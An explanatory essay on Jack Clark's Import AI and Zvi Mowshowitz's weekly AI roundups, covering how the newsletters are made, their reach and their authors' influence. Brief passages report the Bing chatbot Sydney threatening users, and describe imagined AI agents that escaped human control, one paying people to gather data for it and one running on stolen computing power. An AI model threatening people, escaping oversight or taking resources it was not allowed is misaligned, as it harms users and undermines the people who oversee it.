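# Weekly AI newsletters as a way of tracking AI progress: Import AI and Zvi Mowshowitz's roundups

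## The two newsletters and why their authors write them

Jack Clark, a former technology reporter and a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, has written the newsletter Import AI since August 2016. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and game designer, has written weekly AI posts on his blog, Don't Worry About the Vase, since February 2023. He numbers the posts, starting from "AI #1".

Clark picks a handful of research papers and events and explains what each one implies, while Mowshowitz tries to cover nearly everything that happened in the week, from new products to arguments about whether AI will kill everyone. *Who I Follow*, a 2026 reading guide on the forum LessWrong, recommends Mowshowitz for comprehensive coverage and Clark for choosing a few things well and covering them in depth.

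Both newsletters are free to read. Clark posts full issues on his website and emails them through Substack, where paying subscribers can comment and get early access to special essays. A paid subscription to Mowshowitz's Don't Worry About the Vase includes nothing extra, and he asks people to buy one only if they want to give him money and can afford to.

### Clark: from reporting to Import AI

Clark covered data centres and distributed computing for the British technology site The Register, then moved to Bloomberg in 2014 and gradually turned towards AI. According to *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* (2026), a profile on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), he spent two years at Bloomberg printing out research papers and charting their results in computer vision, speech, video and video-game playing. Results in these largely unrelated fields rose along similar exponential curves, and Clark came to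 think he was watching the start of a general-purpose technology. Andrej Karpathy, later a researcher at OpenAI, has recalled that Clark was the only reporter whose questions he kept answering as a doctoral student, because Clark had read the papers.

The first issue of Import AI came out on 1 August 2016. The next day, by the same account, Clark told his colleague Joe Weisenthal that he had left Bloomberg and planned to study AI for a few months, then leave journalism for some kind of work in the field.

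The first issue of *Import AI* (Clark, 2016) listed some papers and made jokes about them, with no hint of a mission. It covered a technique for training neural networks faster, a study of sexist associations in language data, and Google's use of AI to cut the power bill of its data centres. It also described a test in which computers had to work out whom a pronoun referred to, and mostly could not. Clark closed by asking for suggestions.

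Three weeks later, in the fourth issue of *Import AI*, Clark (2016) announced that he was joining OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old. He would be its Strategy and Communications Director, a job he summed up as "explaining AI to the world", and would keep writing the newsletter in his spare time. He rose to policy director, left at the end of 2020 with Dario Amodei and several colleagues, and founded Anthropic with them. By June 2026, when the magazine *Reason* interviewed him, he was running the Anthropic Institute, the company's new forum on the problems AI poses for society. Clark has therefore written almost every issue of *Import AI* while working for an AI lab.

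### Mowshowitz: from Covid to AI

Mowshowitz came to write about AI through writing about Covid. The podcast Clearer Thinking introduced him as a trader, a game designer and competitor, and a startup founder, and none of those jobs involved epidemiology. But by June 2020 he was publishing a Covid post every week. For example, another post followed *Covid-19 6/4* (Zvi, 2020) seven days later.

Mowshowitz's later Covid posts were easy to check because he forecast the coming week's American case and death counts, then printed the outcome next to the forecast. In *Covid 2/16/23* (2023) he predicted 210,000 cases and 2,625 deaths. A week later, he reported 210,000 cases and 2,396 deaths.

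By then he wanted to stop writing weekly Covid posts. In *Covid 2/2/23* (2023) he explained that he had planned to stop when he ran out of material but never did, though he doubted that a weekly Covid post was the right thing to be writing. Then Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot called itself Sydney, threatened some users and declared its love to a New York Times reporter. Mowshowitz, who had a browser full of tabs about it, half-joked that he would have to switch to weekly AI posts, and the replies were enthusiastic and serious. He later said on Complex Systems' *Bet on it* that his own reaction was closer to "oh no", but he tried it, readers liked it, and it grew to fill his whole working day.

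Mowshowitz published *AI #1* between his Covid posts of 16 and 23 February 2023. In the later post, *Covid 2/23/23* (2023), he ended the Covid series after three years and told readers he would not have picked AI as his subject. One reader begged him to keep writing some kind of weekly post, saying that weekly was often enough to stay in touch without being a burden. Another thought his talents would do more good elsewhere.

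In *AI #1*, Mowshowitz set himself the modest task of rounding up Sydney and the week's other AI news for people who did not know LessWrong, where much of the early argument about dangerous AI took place. He left out most things older than a week, most technical matter, speculation about how human-level AI might arrive, and advice on what the reader should do. He called himself an amateur and warned that experts would have little time to correct his drafts because of the "speed premium", his term for the extra value of writing that appears quickly.

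By *AI #5*, at the end of March, Mowshowitz was giving the largest stories their own posts, including the open letter calling for a halt to the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. The weekly roundup covered the "tons of other stuff".

### Clark's case for making AI "legible"

Clark has since written the mission statement that the first issue lacked. It appears, almost word for word, on his Substack page and on the website where Clark keeps his biography. It carries no date, but it comes from his Anthropic years. The argument is short enough to take apart:

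1. AI is changing fast, and the people who can follow it are few. That leaves what economists call an information asymmetry: one side knows much more than the other.
2. Someone who reads the research and explains it in ordinary language makes the field "legible" to a large number of people, and so narrows the gap.
3. Once the gap has narrowed, people will "naturally build the infrastructures" that a period of upheaval requires.
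4. Those infrastructures keep society stable while the technology transforms it.

The first two steps describe what a good science reporter does, and Clark was doing it before he had a theory about it. In the fourth issue of *Import AI*, he compared training a neural network to liquid running up through layers of vessels and washing back down, adjusting numbers on the way, so that readers could see why a new method that skipped the wait might save time. By the eighth issue, he was already pointing readers to tools for coping with the large number of new papers.

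The argument depends on its third step, where Clark assumes that better-informed people will "naturally" build the institutions they need. He does not say who would build them, what they would look like, or why knowledge would lead people to build institutions rather than to panic, profit-seeking or indifference.

Information does sometimes travel the way he hopes. Clark helped found Stanford's AI Index, which tracks the field's progress with data, and sat on the United States' national AI advisory committee. Mowshowitz gave an example from outside AI in his last weekly Covid post. Virginia's state government was working with Metaculus, a site that collects forecasts from the public, and he had heard that officials used the results.

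Mowshowitz's other Covid posts are less encouraging. In late January 2023, an FDA advisory committee voted 21 to 0 to update all Covid vaccines to a newer formula. Mowshowitz thought the formula was already out of date. The committee had the information it needed and agreed on it, and the process went about as smoothly as it could, but it was still too slow to keep up with the virus.

Mowshowitz raised a worse possibility in *AI #1*. He wrote that people notice several companies racing to build AI without enough care, and respond by starting another one. He counted Anthropic's plan to be "competitive" in the name of safety as part of the problem. He also warned against getting people excited about AI, because they may then build it or invest in it. If he is right, a newsletter that makes AI research vivid could speed up the race, since its readers learn what is possible along with what is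 dangerous. Anthropic's founders would answer that a careful lab at the frontier is one of the institutions a stable transition needs.

Still, officials and voters who cannot follow a technology will have trouble governing it. That is a good reason to write a newsletter explaining it, even if stability does not naturally follow.

Clark's recent work suggests that the first two steps have become harder as well. He ends his issues with a short science-fiction story, and the one in *Import AI 482*, from late 2026, imagines a treaty under which machines may not use their own inventions until humans can explain them. Human experts walk through vast buildings, each designed to teach them a single device, and the narrator begins to suspect that the buildings are also teaching them to think like the machines. Clark listed the year's machine-written mathematics papers among his inspirations. People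 may spend tens or hundreds of times longer understanding those papers than the machines spent producing them. In 2016 a diligent reporter could explain to everybody else what researchers already understood, but in the story the experts don't understand the inventions either.

### What Mowshowitz wants from his readers

Mowshowitz also writes to change what people understand, but he is less confident about what they will do with that understanding. On his blog's introductory page, he explains that each roundup begins with "mundane utility", his phrase for the everyday usefulness of language models, then covers ordinary harms and new products. After that, he discusses catastrophic and existential risk, meaning the danger that AI kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. He hopes readers will stay for this discussion, but tells them to read whatever they find valuable. This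 order is sensible for an unwelcome message, because people who come for tips on using chatbots will at least come across the section on extinction.

In *AI #1* Mowshowitz said he had no plan to offer. He saw no company to join or charity to fund that would reliably help, and he thought most of the people working on safety were fooling themselves. Part of his advice was to stop making things worse. He also saw a chance to shape norms if share prices fell at companies that released untested systems. The rationalist movement, the community around LessWrong, had earlier aimed to teach people to think well in general so that they might one day see the danger from AI for themselves, and he still believed in a version of this. Such teaching would be useful even if transformative AI never arrived, and he pointed out that public opinion can change within a few years.

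Like Clark, Mowshowitz starts from understanding and hopes for better collective behaviour. But he considers this a long shot, and he asked readers not to dwell on that part of the post.

Mowshowitz's idea of his audience has since shifted. The first roundup was supposed to be accessible to outsiders, but one commenter complained that essays like his were very hard to pass on to friends who were not steeped in the subject. By March 2025 Mowshowitz more or less agreed. He wrote that he caters to a narrower and more advanced crowd and fails to keep things simple for beginners, and that this limits how widely he can be read. He added that he could change this but mostly chooses not to. He was an amateur in 2023, but he now considers himself a journalist and publishes rules for dealing with sources.

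### Writing as a way of thinking

Some of the reasons for writing these newsletters have little to do with readers. Mowshowitz describes his blog as a mixture of quick updates, which look like a service to subscribers, and "long term world model building", which is at least as much for himself. By model building he means working out how the parts of the world fit together and affect one another.

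In March 2025, Mowshowitz explained how the two connect while disagreeing with the investor Marc Andreessen about writing method. Andreessen writes a fast outline, often in bullet points, and then fills in the details. Mowshowitz finds out what he thinks by writing the details, and he claimed that someone who has only bullet points does not yet know what they think. This draws on an old rationalist warning against writing the bottom line first: a writer who starts from the conclusion will spend the rest of the essay looking for support and will not notice if there is none. A commenter replied that Andreessen may have done his thinking earlier, in conversation. That seems fair, and Mowshowitz may be describing only how he himself thinks.

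He has stuck to it, though. In November 2025 he wrote that when he needs to work out what to say, he starts writing, sees what it looks like, and perhaps deletes it and tries again. Because he has a weekly deadline, he has to form a view on dozens of events he might otherwise have ignored. The roundups are longer as a result, since he publishes his reasoning along with his conclusions.

Clark has said much less about what he gets from Import AI. He says he loves writing in ways that help people, and that this is one reason the newsletter has lasted. He also lists its science-fiction stories among his hobbies. He had been printing papers and drawing charts for two years before the first issue, and when it went out he was about to set aside several months to study the field. Import AI probably began as his own reading notes, and the argument about the stability of society came later.

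## How an issue is put together each week

Clark publishes Import AI on Mondays, and Mowshowitz publishes his weekly roundup on Thursdays. By then, each has to find the week's material, choose from it, summarise it and decide what he thinks of it. Recent issues of Import AI cover four to six items each, at some length. Mowshowitz's roundup has about thirty sections, many with several items.

### Finding and choosing the material

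Clark usually opens an issue by saying that Import AI "runs on arXiv", the public archive where most AI papers appear before peer review, and on reader feedback. About half of the newsletter now comes from arXiv. In issues 476, 480, 481 and 482, from October and November 2026, Clark linked nine of the 19 items to arXiv papers. Nearly all the others came from the websites or social media accounts of the companies and research groups he was covering.

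Clark sometimes mentions in passing why he chose an item. Issue 481 covers a paper, with "CucumberVision at the Edge" in its title, on how well small, cheap computers can measure the length of cucumbers in a greenhouse. Expecting readers to wonder why he included it, Clark wrote that he enjoyed the "accidental poetry" of such papers and that they give a good sense of what applied AI looks like.

He has also developed a habit of asking how an AI would use what a paper describes. In *Import AI 480*, after Meta published details of a glove that records how hands move and grip, Clark imagined an AI that had escaped human control paying people to wear the glove so that the AI could direct their work and collect data from them. He added that he was not endorsing this future. In the previous issue, he summarised a report of more than 100 pages by American military intelligence on weapons in space,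 which he had read to relax because working in AI can be stressful.

Mowshowitz has to search more widely. In a 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *The AI Safety Debates with Zvi Mowshowitz*, he said he wanted people to be able to ignore AI all week and then catch up by reading him once. He followed two lists of Twitter accounts, one of rationalists and one of people in AI, and used a feed reader for blogs. He dealt immediately with anything he could handle in two minutes. He opened everything else in its own window and later decided which section of the week's post it belonged in.

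Podcasts took up the most of his time. He could follow a detailed conversation at about 1.3 times normal speed, but he told The Cognitive Revolution that reading a transcript was at least twice as fast as that, and probably three or four times. So many three-hour interviews were coming out that he had to skip good ones. He once asked his Twitter followers whether a debate on AI risk was worth watching.

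Even a comprehensive roundup leaves out some subjects. In November 2025 Mowshowitz said he had decided that he had no time to look into some of them and would let them be "someone else's department".

### An Import AI item, piece by piece

*Import AI 476* (Clark, 2026) opens with an item on Humanity's Sixth Sense, a new benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing AI systems). The item follows Clark's usual pattern. It starts with a bold headline, "New benchmark shows how AI models lack intuitive visual reasoning", followed by a one-line comment in italics. Clark then explains that the startups Elorian and Scale AI made the benchmark, and that it tests whether a model can work out things a scene implies but does not show. For example, one question gives the model a picture of a bookcase and asks whether more books would fit.

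The next part covers the method. The benchmark has 522 questions about 288 images and 234 video clips. The questions cover what happened before the scene, what will happen next, what fits or is within reach, people's intentions, and the patterns and rules that a scene implies.

Clark then gives the results. People got 93.1% of the questions right on the first attempt, and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6%. Two Chinese models that anyone can download scored about 26%. Clark also reports the most common mistakes. In 21% of failures the model missed a detail that decided the answer, and in 20% it misidentified an object or person. He breaks the scores down by image, video, time and space, but leaves out the scores for questions about intentions and patterns. Astra got 58.2% on time and 53.6% on space, so it presumably did worse on the questions he left out.

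Clark gives his own view in the "Why this matters" note. Despite his headline, he finds it more interesting that language models perform as well as they do. Many people have argued that true visual reasoning would need a different kind of system, one that models the space around it and reasons from that model. Clark calls Astra's score "something of a counter" to this argument.

The hedge is sensible because the score is inconclusive. Clark doesn't report how a system built around such a world model would score, or how a guesser would, and 53.6% is still far below 93.1%. The note has its own label, so a reader who disagrees with it can still use the numbers above it. The item ends with links to Elorian's announcement and the paper.

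Other notes are more personal, and readers can follow changes in Clark's views from one to the next. Later in the same issue, he covers TasteVal, a test of how well AI systems design experiments and interpret the results. He recalls writing in issue 455 that creativity would be a key variable in how soon AI systems could improve themselves. After seeing TasteVal and the year's results in mathematics, he now thinks it more likely that AI will become able to build its own successors in 2027; he had previously expected 2028.

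### The short story at the end

Clark's closing stories run under the heading "Tech Tales". Issues 476, 478, 480, 481 and 482 have one, and issue 477 has a speech instead.

In the story from issue 481, somebody calling themselves Digital Cornbread fills in a pothole in a small American town and gives $3,000 to a business with a smashed window. Digital Cornbread turns out to be an AI agent that has escaped and is running on stolen computing power. It has spent half its money on the town. After each story, Clark lists what inspired it. The list for this one includes "agents that break good as well as agents that break bad".

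Clark has hinted at what the fiction is for. He introduced the story in *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026) as an attempt to think through what a good outcome from the singularity might look like, using "singularity" to mean a time when science moves faster than people can follow. In *Import AI 471*, Clark (2026) invited readers to an evening with the novelist Robin Sloan and said they would discuss how imagined futures can be "a mirror to today's reality". The stories seem to serve some of the same purposes as the "Why this matters" notes, with more room for speculation. Clark has to stay close to a paper when he writes a note on AI agents, but in a story he can ask what a town would do about a criminal that fixes its roads.

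### The sections of a weekly roundup

*AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) came out on 26 November, Thanksgiving Day. After giving thanks, Mowshowitz runs through the week's main events, linking to his posts about them or promising to cover them. A table of contents follows, with 31 headings and a few words on what each section contains. Beside "On Writing", for instance, he adds that AIs "remain remarkably bad at it".

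Of the 31 headings, 18 had appeared word for word the week before. Cyberattacks go under "The Hackening" and company finances under "Show Me the Money", and the last section is always "The Lighter Side". Regular readers can go straight to the parts they care about, and Mowshowitz has a place for each story he has open in a browser window. He makes up new headings for stories that don't fit, such as "The Ballad of Jensen Huang", about the return of Nvidia's chief executive.

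Six of the headings are in bold, apparently because he thinks those sections matter most. They include one on Google's new model, Gemini 4 Neon, and one on a request that Anthropic stop retiring old versions of Claude. The post is long, so the bold headings help readers who have only ten minutes choose what to read.

### What happens to the overflow

Clark tends to give most or all of an issue to a subject too large for a single item. *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) has an essay, part of an occasional series, on what happens to the internet as AI agents fill it and talk to one another. *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026) is the text of a lecture he gave at the IMF's meeting in Bangkok, in which he told economists and officials that the singularity had begun. The lecture concentrated on the benefits of AI, and Clark told his readers he would cover the risks in coming issues.

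Mowshowitz also writes posts outside the weekly roundup. In April 2026 he published three in three days on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, less than a week after finishing a series on another Anthropic model, and the weekly roundup followed on the fourth day. He posted every weekday from 9 to 23 April. A regular section of the roundup can also become a separate post. "Quickly, There's No Time", his heading for news about how soon very powerful AI might arrive, became one on 18 November after the evaluation group METR reported that AI research was speeding up. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he covered several people's new forecasts and promised another post about a podcast with the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He published that post two days later.

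He doesn't always keep up so well. OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in the middle of November, and it took him three issues to finish with them:

- On 19 November, in *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he reported that early reactions were unpromising but that it was "very early days". He had a post ready on the system card, the document in which OpenAI describes its safety tests. He would cover what the models could do a week later, once people had spent some time with them.
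- On 26 November, in *AI #196*, the system card post was out but the one on capabilities was not. Mowshowitz hoped to write it that week. He also thought he owed Gemini 4 Neon a closer look.
- On 3 December, in *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he linked to the finished post and gave his verdict: Astra had the intelligence but had become less useful in many ways. He was still mostly using Claude Opus 5.5.

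Mowshowitz accepts some loss of accuracy to publish quickly, but he deliberately waited the first week because a new model is hard to judge before people have tried it on real work. A backlog caused the second week's delay. By the time he cleared it, he had put off more topics in *AI #197*: a paper from the Center for AI Safety until the following week, and a large story about AI breaking cryptography until the situation was clearer. He had finally covered OpenAI's plan to let outside evaluators work inside the company, in a post he had described as queued two weeks earlier.

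Readers can follow all this because Mowshowitz keeps telling them what coverage he has promised but not yet published. But someone who read only the 19 November roundup would have seen only the first reactions to GPT-6.2.

### The working day and the use of AI

In early 2024, Mowshowitz described his routine to 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He had no fixed timetable, and his work each day depended on the news, his backlog and how interesting things were. Between about 8am and 6pm he was more likely than not to be working on something related to AI, and he estimated that he averaged six or seven hours a day. He tried to take Saturdays off and spent much of Sunday with his family.

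Interruptions don't bother him. In November 2025 he wrote that he switches between tasks all the time and almost needs to when the work is difficult. This habit is useful for following the news, though he once spent a week alone in his apartment to write a long series of essays.

Mowshowitz told The Cognitive Revolution in 2023 that he was producing more than 10,000 words a week, and that the writing was quick compared with getting information and deciding what he thought about it. An AI that wrote first drafts would therefore save him no time. He had tried AI for summaries and found it very bad at them, but he liked using it to find the source of a quotation or explain something he didn't understand.

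Two and a half years later, his view had hardly changed. He used AI for almost none of the writing, because he thought it had terrible taste and made awful suggestions with great confidence. He also worried that it would make him sound like everybody else. He found it reliable on spelling and grammar, and good enough at spotting factual errors that he thought he should always ask for a list. Outside the writing, he used it a lot to check facts, make rough estimates and ask questions about the papers he cared about.

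The line in *AI #196* about AIs being bad at writing suggests that Mowshowitz still feels the same. In that issue's introduction, he also reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. So AI has made enormous progress since 2023 but hasn't taken over writing his newsletter. This may be partly because he writes to find out what he thinks, which he can't delegate.

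### How regular they are

Both authors number their issues, so missed weeks are easy to count. The table shows how many issues followed the first one in each period.

| Newsletter | Period | Further issues | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Import AI | 1 August 2016 to 23 November 2026 | 481 | 538 |
| Import AI | 2 February to 23 November 2026 | 39 | 42 |
| Weekly roundup | February 2023 to 3 December 2026 | 196 | 197 |
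| Weekly roundup | 23 April to 3 December 2026 | 32 | 32 |

Mowshowitz is one issue short of a perfect weekly record over almost four years. He is sometimes slightly late. *AI #164* appeared on a Friday because he gave the Thursday to a podcast interview with Jensen Huang. Clark has skipped five or six weeks a year on average, and three since February 2026. One of those three fell between issue 471, on 31 August, and *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026), on 21 September.

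When time is short, Clark would rather publish a shorter issue than publish late. In *Import AI 387*, he apologised for a shorter issue than usual and explained that he had decided it was better to "keep the weekly cadence" than to save up sections for a fuller but less frequent newsletter.

There is some evidence that a schedule helps people write. In *Contingency Management in Writing and the Appearance of Creative Ideas* (1983), the psychologist Robert Boice tested this by dividing 27 academics who had trouble writing into three groups for ten weeks. One group put off all writing that wasn't urgent. Another scheduled five sessions a week but wrote only if they felt like it. The third had the same schedule but had to write in every session or face a penalty.

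The academics who had to write produced 3.2 pages a day, compared with 0.9 for those who waited until they felt like it and 0.2 for those who avoided writing. They also noted down more new ideas, about one a day, compared with one every two days for those who waited and one every five days for those who avoided writing. This suggests that writing can lead to new ideas.

The experiment was also small, with nine people in each group. All of them struggled to write, which Mowshowitz plainly does not. Boice combined the schedule with a penalty, so the penalty may explain much of the effect. He counted pages and ideas, which don't show whether the writing was any good. A newsletter writer does face something like Boice's penalty, since thousands of people notice when an issue fails to arrive. But the experiment lasted ten weeks, which is short compared with ten years of writing a newsletter.

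### The cost of keeping it up

On 19 November 2026, Mowshowitz told readers that he was "finally" taking a real vacation. He was going to Las Vegas with friends until Sunday to do things unrelated to AI. Before leaving, he finished that week's roundup and queued posts for the weekend.

When Mowshowitz got back from vacation, he had the Riemann hypothesis and the upheaval at Nvidia to deal with, as well as GPT-6.2. He was very glad to have gone, but asked in *AI #196* whether he would ever dare take a vacation again, and linked the question to a prediction market on the answer. A week later, he wrote that he had needed to go back to "the full seven-day schedule" and was still behind. In 2024 he had been trying to keep his Saturdays free.

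Mowshowitz told 80,000 Hours that he had expected writing about AI full time to be bad for him psychologically. The worst period was the end of 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive and arguments about AI turned hostile. By early 2024 he felt more or less normal again and thought he was coping much better than he had feared.

The Alignment Newsletter, a weekly run by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, stopped in July 2022 after 173 issues. Shah started it in April 2018, when he was a doctoral student at Berkeley. Each week he summarised new research on making AI systems do what people want and added his own opinion, much as Clark does in his notes. Other researchers helped him with the summaries, but the issues still became less frequent. In the month the newsletter stopped, he apologised for a gap of several months and said he could not promise to publish every week. He had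 been busy, but he admitted that he had also grown a bit tired of writing it.

Shah fit the newsletter around a research career, as Clark fits Import AI around his work at Anthropic. Clark has kept going more than twice as long, perhaps because he lets himself cover a paper about cucumbers, write a short issue, or skip a week.

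## Who the newsletters reach and what effect they have had

Clark and Mowshowitz don't give subscriber totals in their recent issues. Substack shows likes and comments, and the numbers are small. The Import AI issue with Clark's lecture to the IMF had 88 likes and 19 comments about a day after it went out. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* had 38 likes and 8 comments in an early count, and *AI #197*, the following week, had 21 likes and 9 comments.

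The real readership must be much larger, since people who read an issue in their email have little reason to visit the website and press a button. The Substack counts also leave out anyone who reads Import AI on Clark's own site or Mowshowitz's posts on LessWrong.

Mowshowitz has said more about how his readership varies between posts than about its size. In November 2025 he wrote that his most popular posts never get twice the views of a typical one, and that his least popular get at most 30% fewer. He probably has a steady group of readers who open most of what he sends, since a blog that relied on strangers sharing its posts would have much bigger peaks in views.

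Mowshowitz's least popular posts are those devoted entirely to AI policy or to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. He would like to write more about games, but he has found that it drives readers away for good.

### From Import AI to the IMF

On 17 October 2026, Clark gave the prestigious Per Jacobsson lecture at the annual meetings of the IMF and World Bank in Bangkok. The previous year's speaker was the president of Singapore, Tharman Shanmugaratnam (*An Era of Possibility*, 2025). The Chinese news service 财联社 reported that Clark spoke to hundreds of government and finance officials (*Anthropic联合创始人：AI有望令美国GDP提升近50% 但恐超出人类掌控*, 2026).

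Clark traced the idea of the singularity to a 1993 essay by the writer Vernor Vinge, and used the economics of research to argue that the singularity had begun. For the last half century, countries have employed more and more researchers, but each researcher has produced less. Training a new group of human researchers can take 10 or 15 years, while anyone with enough computers can copy an AI researcher immediately. There are about ten million scientists in the world, and Clark asked what would happen if they could direct a billion virtual ones.

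This depends on AI being able to do original research, so Clark spent much of the lecture on evidence that it can. He mentioned the year's mathematical results and viruses that researchers had designed with AI. On FrontierMath, a test of hard problems from professional mathematicians, the best score had risen from 2% at its launch in November 2024 to 94%. He finished with TheoPhysEval, a set of 50 unpublished physics problems. GPT-6 Astra kept rejecting some of the experts' answers, and its score rose during marking when the experts found that it was right.

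Clark then cited Anthropic's own economic modelling, which projects that American GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 if AI systems can do a broad range of tasks by themselves and businesses adopt them quickly. GDP is now a little over $30 trillion, so the economy would have to grow by about 10% a year. Clark admitted that this sounds outlandish.

He advised governments to build laboratories and robotic equipment, and to find faster ways to put discoveries into use, because having many new drugs is little help if doctors can test only a few. He also called for the strictest human oversight of AI in biology, and for "unusual and serious rules" for AI and the companies that build it.

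Clark says that speeches like this "draw heavily from the newsletter". In Bangkok, for example, he extended his argument about creativity from issue 476, saying that a system creative enough for frontier science would probably do well in many other fields too.

Clark also uses old issues as a database. For an essay on AI systems that build their own successors, he had an AI search the newsletter's archive for everything he had written about AI doing AI research, then read the papers he had covered and graph their data. He also draws on his speeches for the newsletter. He turned a 2026 lecture at Oxford into issue 458, and he cited the Bangkok speech in issue 480 when he covered a new proof in quantum computing.

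### How the press and economists responded

Much of the press coverage focused on the $44 trillion figure, which takes up one paragraph of a long speech. 财联社 correctly described it as a rise of nearly 50% and noted that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* (2026) described the rise as a near doubling, although the two figures it gave work out to a rise of 47%.

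The most critical report was EconoTimes' *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026). It noted that the 94% score on FrontierMath excludes a separate top tier of 43 problems, and that AI agents had succeeded on set physics problems but had not yet made advances in theoretical physics. The second point applies less to mathematics, where AI had already solved famous open problems. The article also treated TheoPhysEval as separate evidence, though Clark had discussed it at length.

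For an economist's view, the article cited an April 2026 note in which IMF staff wrote that AI's effect on growth will depend on how widely people adopt it, which in turn depends on energy, data centres, institutions and how firms reorganise. They also warned that a few firms and countries might take most of the gains. The IMF staff weren't replying to Clark, whose lecture came six months later, but they identified his most questionable assumption, that AI will spread quickly. His $44 trillion figure requires this as well as continued improvement in AI.

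A week later, the EconoTimes article *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reported the figure alongside a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which roughly four in five respondents thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030.

In Bangkok, Gita Bhatt, editor of the IMF's magazine *F&D*, asked Clark whether a handful of companies and countries would capture the gains. He agreed that this was always a risk. He said that if he were finance minister of a poor country, he would not spend on expensive power plants or data centres. He would put a little into measuring changes in the labour market and some into work placements for graduates, and invest the rest in companies that supply AI, science and robotics.

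The IMF therefore gave Clark's ideas a large and powerful audience, but officials may not act on them. In the lecture, Clark said he had spent ten years telling governments to build electricity capacity and data centres, and that "not many policymakers listened". He was writing Import AI throughout that time.

### The dispute with David Sacks

Clark's writing had provoked the White House a year earlier. On 13 October 2025, he shared an Import AI essay, "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* reported that he wrote he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading, and that people were dealing with "a real and mysterious creature". He thought people had to admit the creature was real before they could learn to live with it. He wanted AI companies to be open about what they were building and to listen to people's concerns.

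David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's "AI czar", answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Bryan Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit a company's own interests. Sacks was suggesting that Anthropic wanted to scare politicians into passing laws that would hurt smaller competitors. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging startups.

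Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. The following week, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded in a statement. In a passage quoted by Market Briefs, he promised useful products and honesty about risks and benefits, and said the company would work with anyone serious about getting AI right.

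The quarrel was more about state AI laws than about Clark's description of AI as a creature. Axios reported in *New AI battle* (2025) that the White House had backed a ten-year ban on such laws. Anthropic called the ban "too blunt" and, after it failed, endorsed a major AI bill in California. Axios thought both sides could be accused of hypocrisy, since Sacks and some of his colleagues came from wealthy Silicon Valley circles and Anthropic was spending billions on the technology it feared. We can't tell from Clark's essay whether Sacks was right, because Anthropic could have benefited from the rules it supported even if Clark was sincerely afraid.

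The essay did get attention. Dave Lee's Bloomberg column *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target* (2025) covered the dispute, and Mathew Ingram discussed the essay within days in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2025). But Lee thought frustration with Anthropic had been building for months, so Sacks might well have attacked the company over something else. If the essay affected federal policy at all, the effect may have been the opposite of what Clark wanted. Axios expected Anthropic's work on regulation to help it recruit safety-minded researchers but not to win it allies in Trump's Washington.

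### Ideas at second hand

Most of the people a successful post reaches have never read it. They hear about it from somebody who has. Mowshowitz came across this observation, by the writer Alex Danco, in November 2025 and connected it to his own account of how ideas spread. He divides people into four levels:

1. People at the first level come up with new ideas.
2. People at the second understand those ideas, compare and combine them, and explain them to the third.
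3. People at the third can explain them to the general public.
4. The public is mostly at the fourth level, and passes around a simplified and garbled version.

People at each level can follow those at the level above and rephrase what they hear for those at the level below. The same person can be at the first level on one subject and lower on another. Mowshowitz thinks a writer can simplify an idea for a wide audience, but that it is very hard for the same piece to also convey the full idea to other experts.

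Clark and Mowshowitz do much of their work at the second level, reading what researchers have written and explaining it to people who will explain it to others. The message can lose detail as those people pass it on. Mowshowitz cites a rationalist rule of thumb that a message that spreads widely ends up about five words long. Coverage of Clark's Bangkok lecture gave some readers the figure "$44 trillion by 2030" without the conditions he had attached to it.

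Mowshowitz says he almost never goes viral himself. His ideas spread when others quote or repackage them, and he believes much of his impact comes from "the right statement reaching the right person". This is plausible, since one official who changes a clause in a bill matters more than thousands of people who click on a link. But it is very hard to check, because people who repackage an idea may not say, or remember, where it came from. With modest page views, Mowshowitz also has a reason to want to believe it.

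### Grants and advice

Mowshowitz's influence is easier to see when he recommends grants. He has done this in at least two rounds for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives money to charities working on AI safety. In a 2025 interview on The Cognitive Revolution, *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom*, he described a round of roughly $10 million that received more than 400 proposals, about 125 of which passed the first filter.

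He could properly investigate only about ten of them. For the rest, he relied on the applications, other recommenders and what he already knew. Many of the charities had applied before, so he asked them what had changed since they last applied. He also looked for places where the fund's money would make the most difference. For example, he gave a research group called ACS a high ranking partly because it was running out of money.

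His first choice in both rounds was the AI Futures Project, led by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo. Mowshowitz thinks he was the only recommender to rank it so high in the earlier round, when the group was having trouble getting certain other funding. It then published *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of how AI might develop, and by the 2025 round several other recommenders also ranked the group near the top. This is the best evidence that Mowshowitz made a difference, because he backed the group before most others did, when it had fewer sources of funding. However, the account is his own, and he was one of several people advising on the money.

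Mowshowitz has since taken on more of this work. In November 2026, he gave thanks that people trusted him to distribute "remarkably large amounts of money" and that many, whom he didn't name, were listening to his advice in public and in private. He is also a recommender for Lightcone Commons, which he suggests to people who have a lot of money to give but no time to choose where it goes.

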